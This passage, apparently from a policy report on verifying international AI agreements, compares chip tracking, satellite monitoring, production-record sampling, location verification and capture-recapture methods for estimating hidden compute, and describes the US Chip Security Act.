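Researchers disagree about how an inspectorate should close this gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory, because they doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and two such clusters exceed the threshold capacity. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10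 MW, so a state could put these clusters in existing buildings. The search also gets harder as chips become more efficient. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, the rate they cite, the same computing capacity will need only about 2.3 MW after two years.

Searching for buildings would also take inspectors to many places that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart note that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, and that some sites run governments' classified networks. The chip supply chain is much narrower, with fewer than 20 factories needed for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable against a determined state.

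*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues for using satellites to track data centres. In April 2025, the company building a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. In both cases, outsiders checked a company's account without its permission. Chip records cannot provide this independent check if they are kept by the companies or governments under suspicion.

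But FAS studied sites of at least 50–100 MW whose locations were already known. It considers satellite images much better for following construction than for finding unknown data centres, and says smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings. The two positions therefore differ less than they seem to. A state building a hidden site on the scale of Colossus 2 has to worry about satellites, while a state hiding 10,000 chips has to worry mainly about how to obtain them, and it may have bought them before tracking began.

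IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally and that the government track sales of American chips.

*Plan A* allows for the possibility that some chips may escape and describes how far a secret project could get with them. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. With so small a share, it falls far behind the legal developers and advances slowly. A covert project could copy better algorithms from open research, so the plan favours progress through more computing power instead. The AI Futures Project expects better verification methods, including lie detectors, to rule out covert projects by 2040.

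This reasoning suits an agreement meant to stop anyone from secretly overtaking everyone else. It does not help with a fixed ceiling on training compute, since 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 14 hours. The reasoning also assumes that the legal projects keep growing, so a treaty that froze them would weaken it.

Ordinary computers are another gap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends *Plan A*, argues that even if the Chinese government could enlist 5–10% of the world's computers for a rival project, it could not do so secretly. If consumer hardware production seemed likely to double, *Plan A* suggests capping it, redesigning the chips so they cannot train AI, or both.

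### Measuring coverage from production records

The inspectorate could compare the register with the factories' production records. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). If the factories listed every chip's serial number, inspectors could subtract the chips that owners had registered or verifiably destroyed, and the rest would be unaccounted for.

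Inspectors could also draw their sample from the factories' list of serial numbers instead of the operators' declarations. A smuggled chip is then as likely to be selected as any other, and if it is selected, its owner has to produce it or explain its absence. If inspectors drew about 2,240 serial numbers at random from 7.2 million and found every chip in the sample, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 9,650 of the 7.2 million were missing.

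Some chips break and owners throw them away. If 2% had gone missing this way, inspectors would fail to find about 45 of the 2,240, and the upper bound would rise to about 2.6%, or some 185,000 chips. Inspectors could not tell the discarded chips from hidden ones, so owners would have to keep broken chips until inspectors had seen them destroyed. But a rule introduced now could not account for chips that owners have already scrapped.

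The list could be incomplete. If the makers of the other 10% of chips kept their records secret, the list could cover as little as 90% of chips even if it included every TSMC chip. Public production estimates are too imprecise to replace those records, because the count has to be accurate to about 0.13% and Epoch AI's sales figures are often uncertain by a factor of about 1.5.

A comparison of this kind has raised suspicions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 apparently missing chips would have the capacity of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has publicly established where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

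Forged labels can hide missing servers. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen cites a press investigation which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of smuggled servers onto other machines. An inspector who reads only the label would count the smuggled server as present. Comparing the label with an identity stored inside the chip would make this deception much harder.

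### Measuring coverage from location checks

With the signal-timing checks suggested for exported chips, the inspectorate might not have to visit every chip on the production list. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which the chip replies to a trusted "landmark" server with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the signal's travel time allows.

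A chip's identity depends on a secret key inside it. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, for instance by putting the key in another device near the landmark server. The real chip could then work anywhere while the inspectorate counted it as present. Detecting this would require a physical check of the place the answer came from.

A chip's failure to answer is also ambiguous, since the chip may be switched off, broken, in storage or in a hidden cluster, or it may be an older chip with no way to answer. If 1% of the 7.2 million chips were silent at any time, 72,000 would need an explanation, more than seven times the threshold capacity. Inspectors could check a random sample of the silent chips, which would take fewer checks than sampling the whole stock because hidden chips would be a much larger share of this group. If 9,650 of the 72,000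 were hidden, about 21 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that a hidden chip cannot pass as a broken one.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. The inspectorate could estimate the number of sites the same way, treating the register as one catch and an independent list of sites as the other.

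Suppose satellite images, power records and tips lead to 300 data centres with AI chips, and 285 of them are on a register of 2,000. The estimated coverage is 285/300, or 95%, which implies about 2,105 sites in total. The formula is:

total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both lists

The result counts sites, so it says little about capacity unless the inspectorate makes separate estimates for large and small ones.

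The method assumes that being on one list does not affect a site's chance of being on the other. Concealment violates this assumption, because an operator who keeps a site off the register will also try to hide it from satellites and informants. The overlap is then too large and the estimated coverage too high. In the extreme case, the outside search finds only sites that nobody tried to hide, so all 300 are on the register and the estimate is 100% however many secret sites exist. The method can therefore give good evidence that the register is incomplete, when the estimate is low, but only weak evidence that it is complete.

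The formula also requires the inspectorate to know which entries match, and Epoch AI's evidence on smuggling shows how much the estimate depends on this. Epoch AI did not make a capture-recapture estimate, but its cases form two lists, one of chips leaving legal channels and one of chips on sale in China. The diversion list totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents and the resale list about 53,000. Cases known to be on both lists account for about 9,200, which would imply a total of 1.6 million.

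Most of the resale list, about 44,000 chips, comes from one report on sales in mid-2025, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of those chips were also counted in a large American indictment that is on the diversion list. If all of them are on the diversion list, the estimated total falls to 282,000. The known matches are doubtful too, because in most of them the same reporting described both the diversion and the sale, so the two lists are not independent samples.

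### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of these checks under the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of American AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had included the measure in its annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

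Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval the measure needed agreed in early December to include it in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed such a bill every year for half a century.

Chipmakers have questioned whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

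The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose location signals or accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice. The objection seems sound, though the department could presumably require random visits in its own rules.

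If the department chose location signals and kept the results, it could build a partial register of American chips abroad. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, chips already installed abroad unless their owners moved them, or Chinese-made chips in China.
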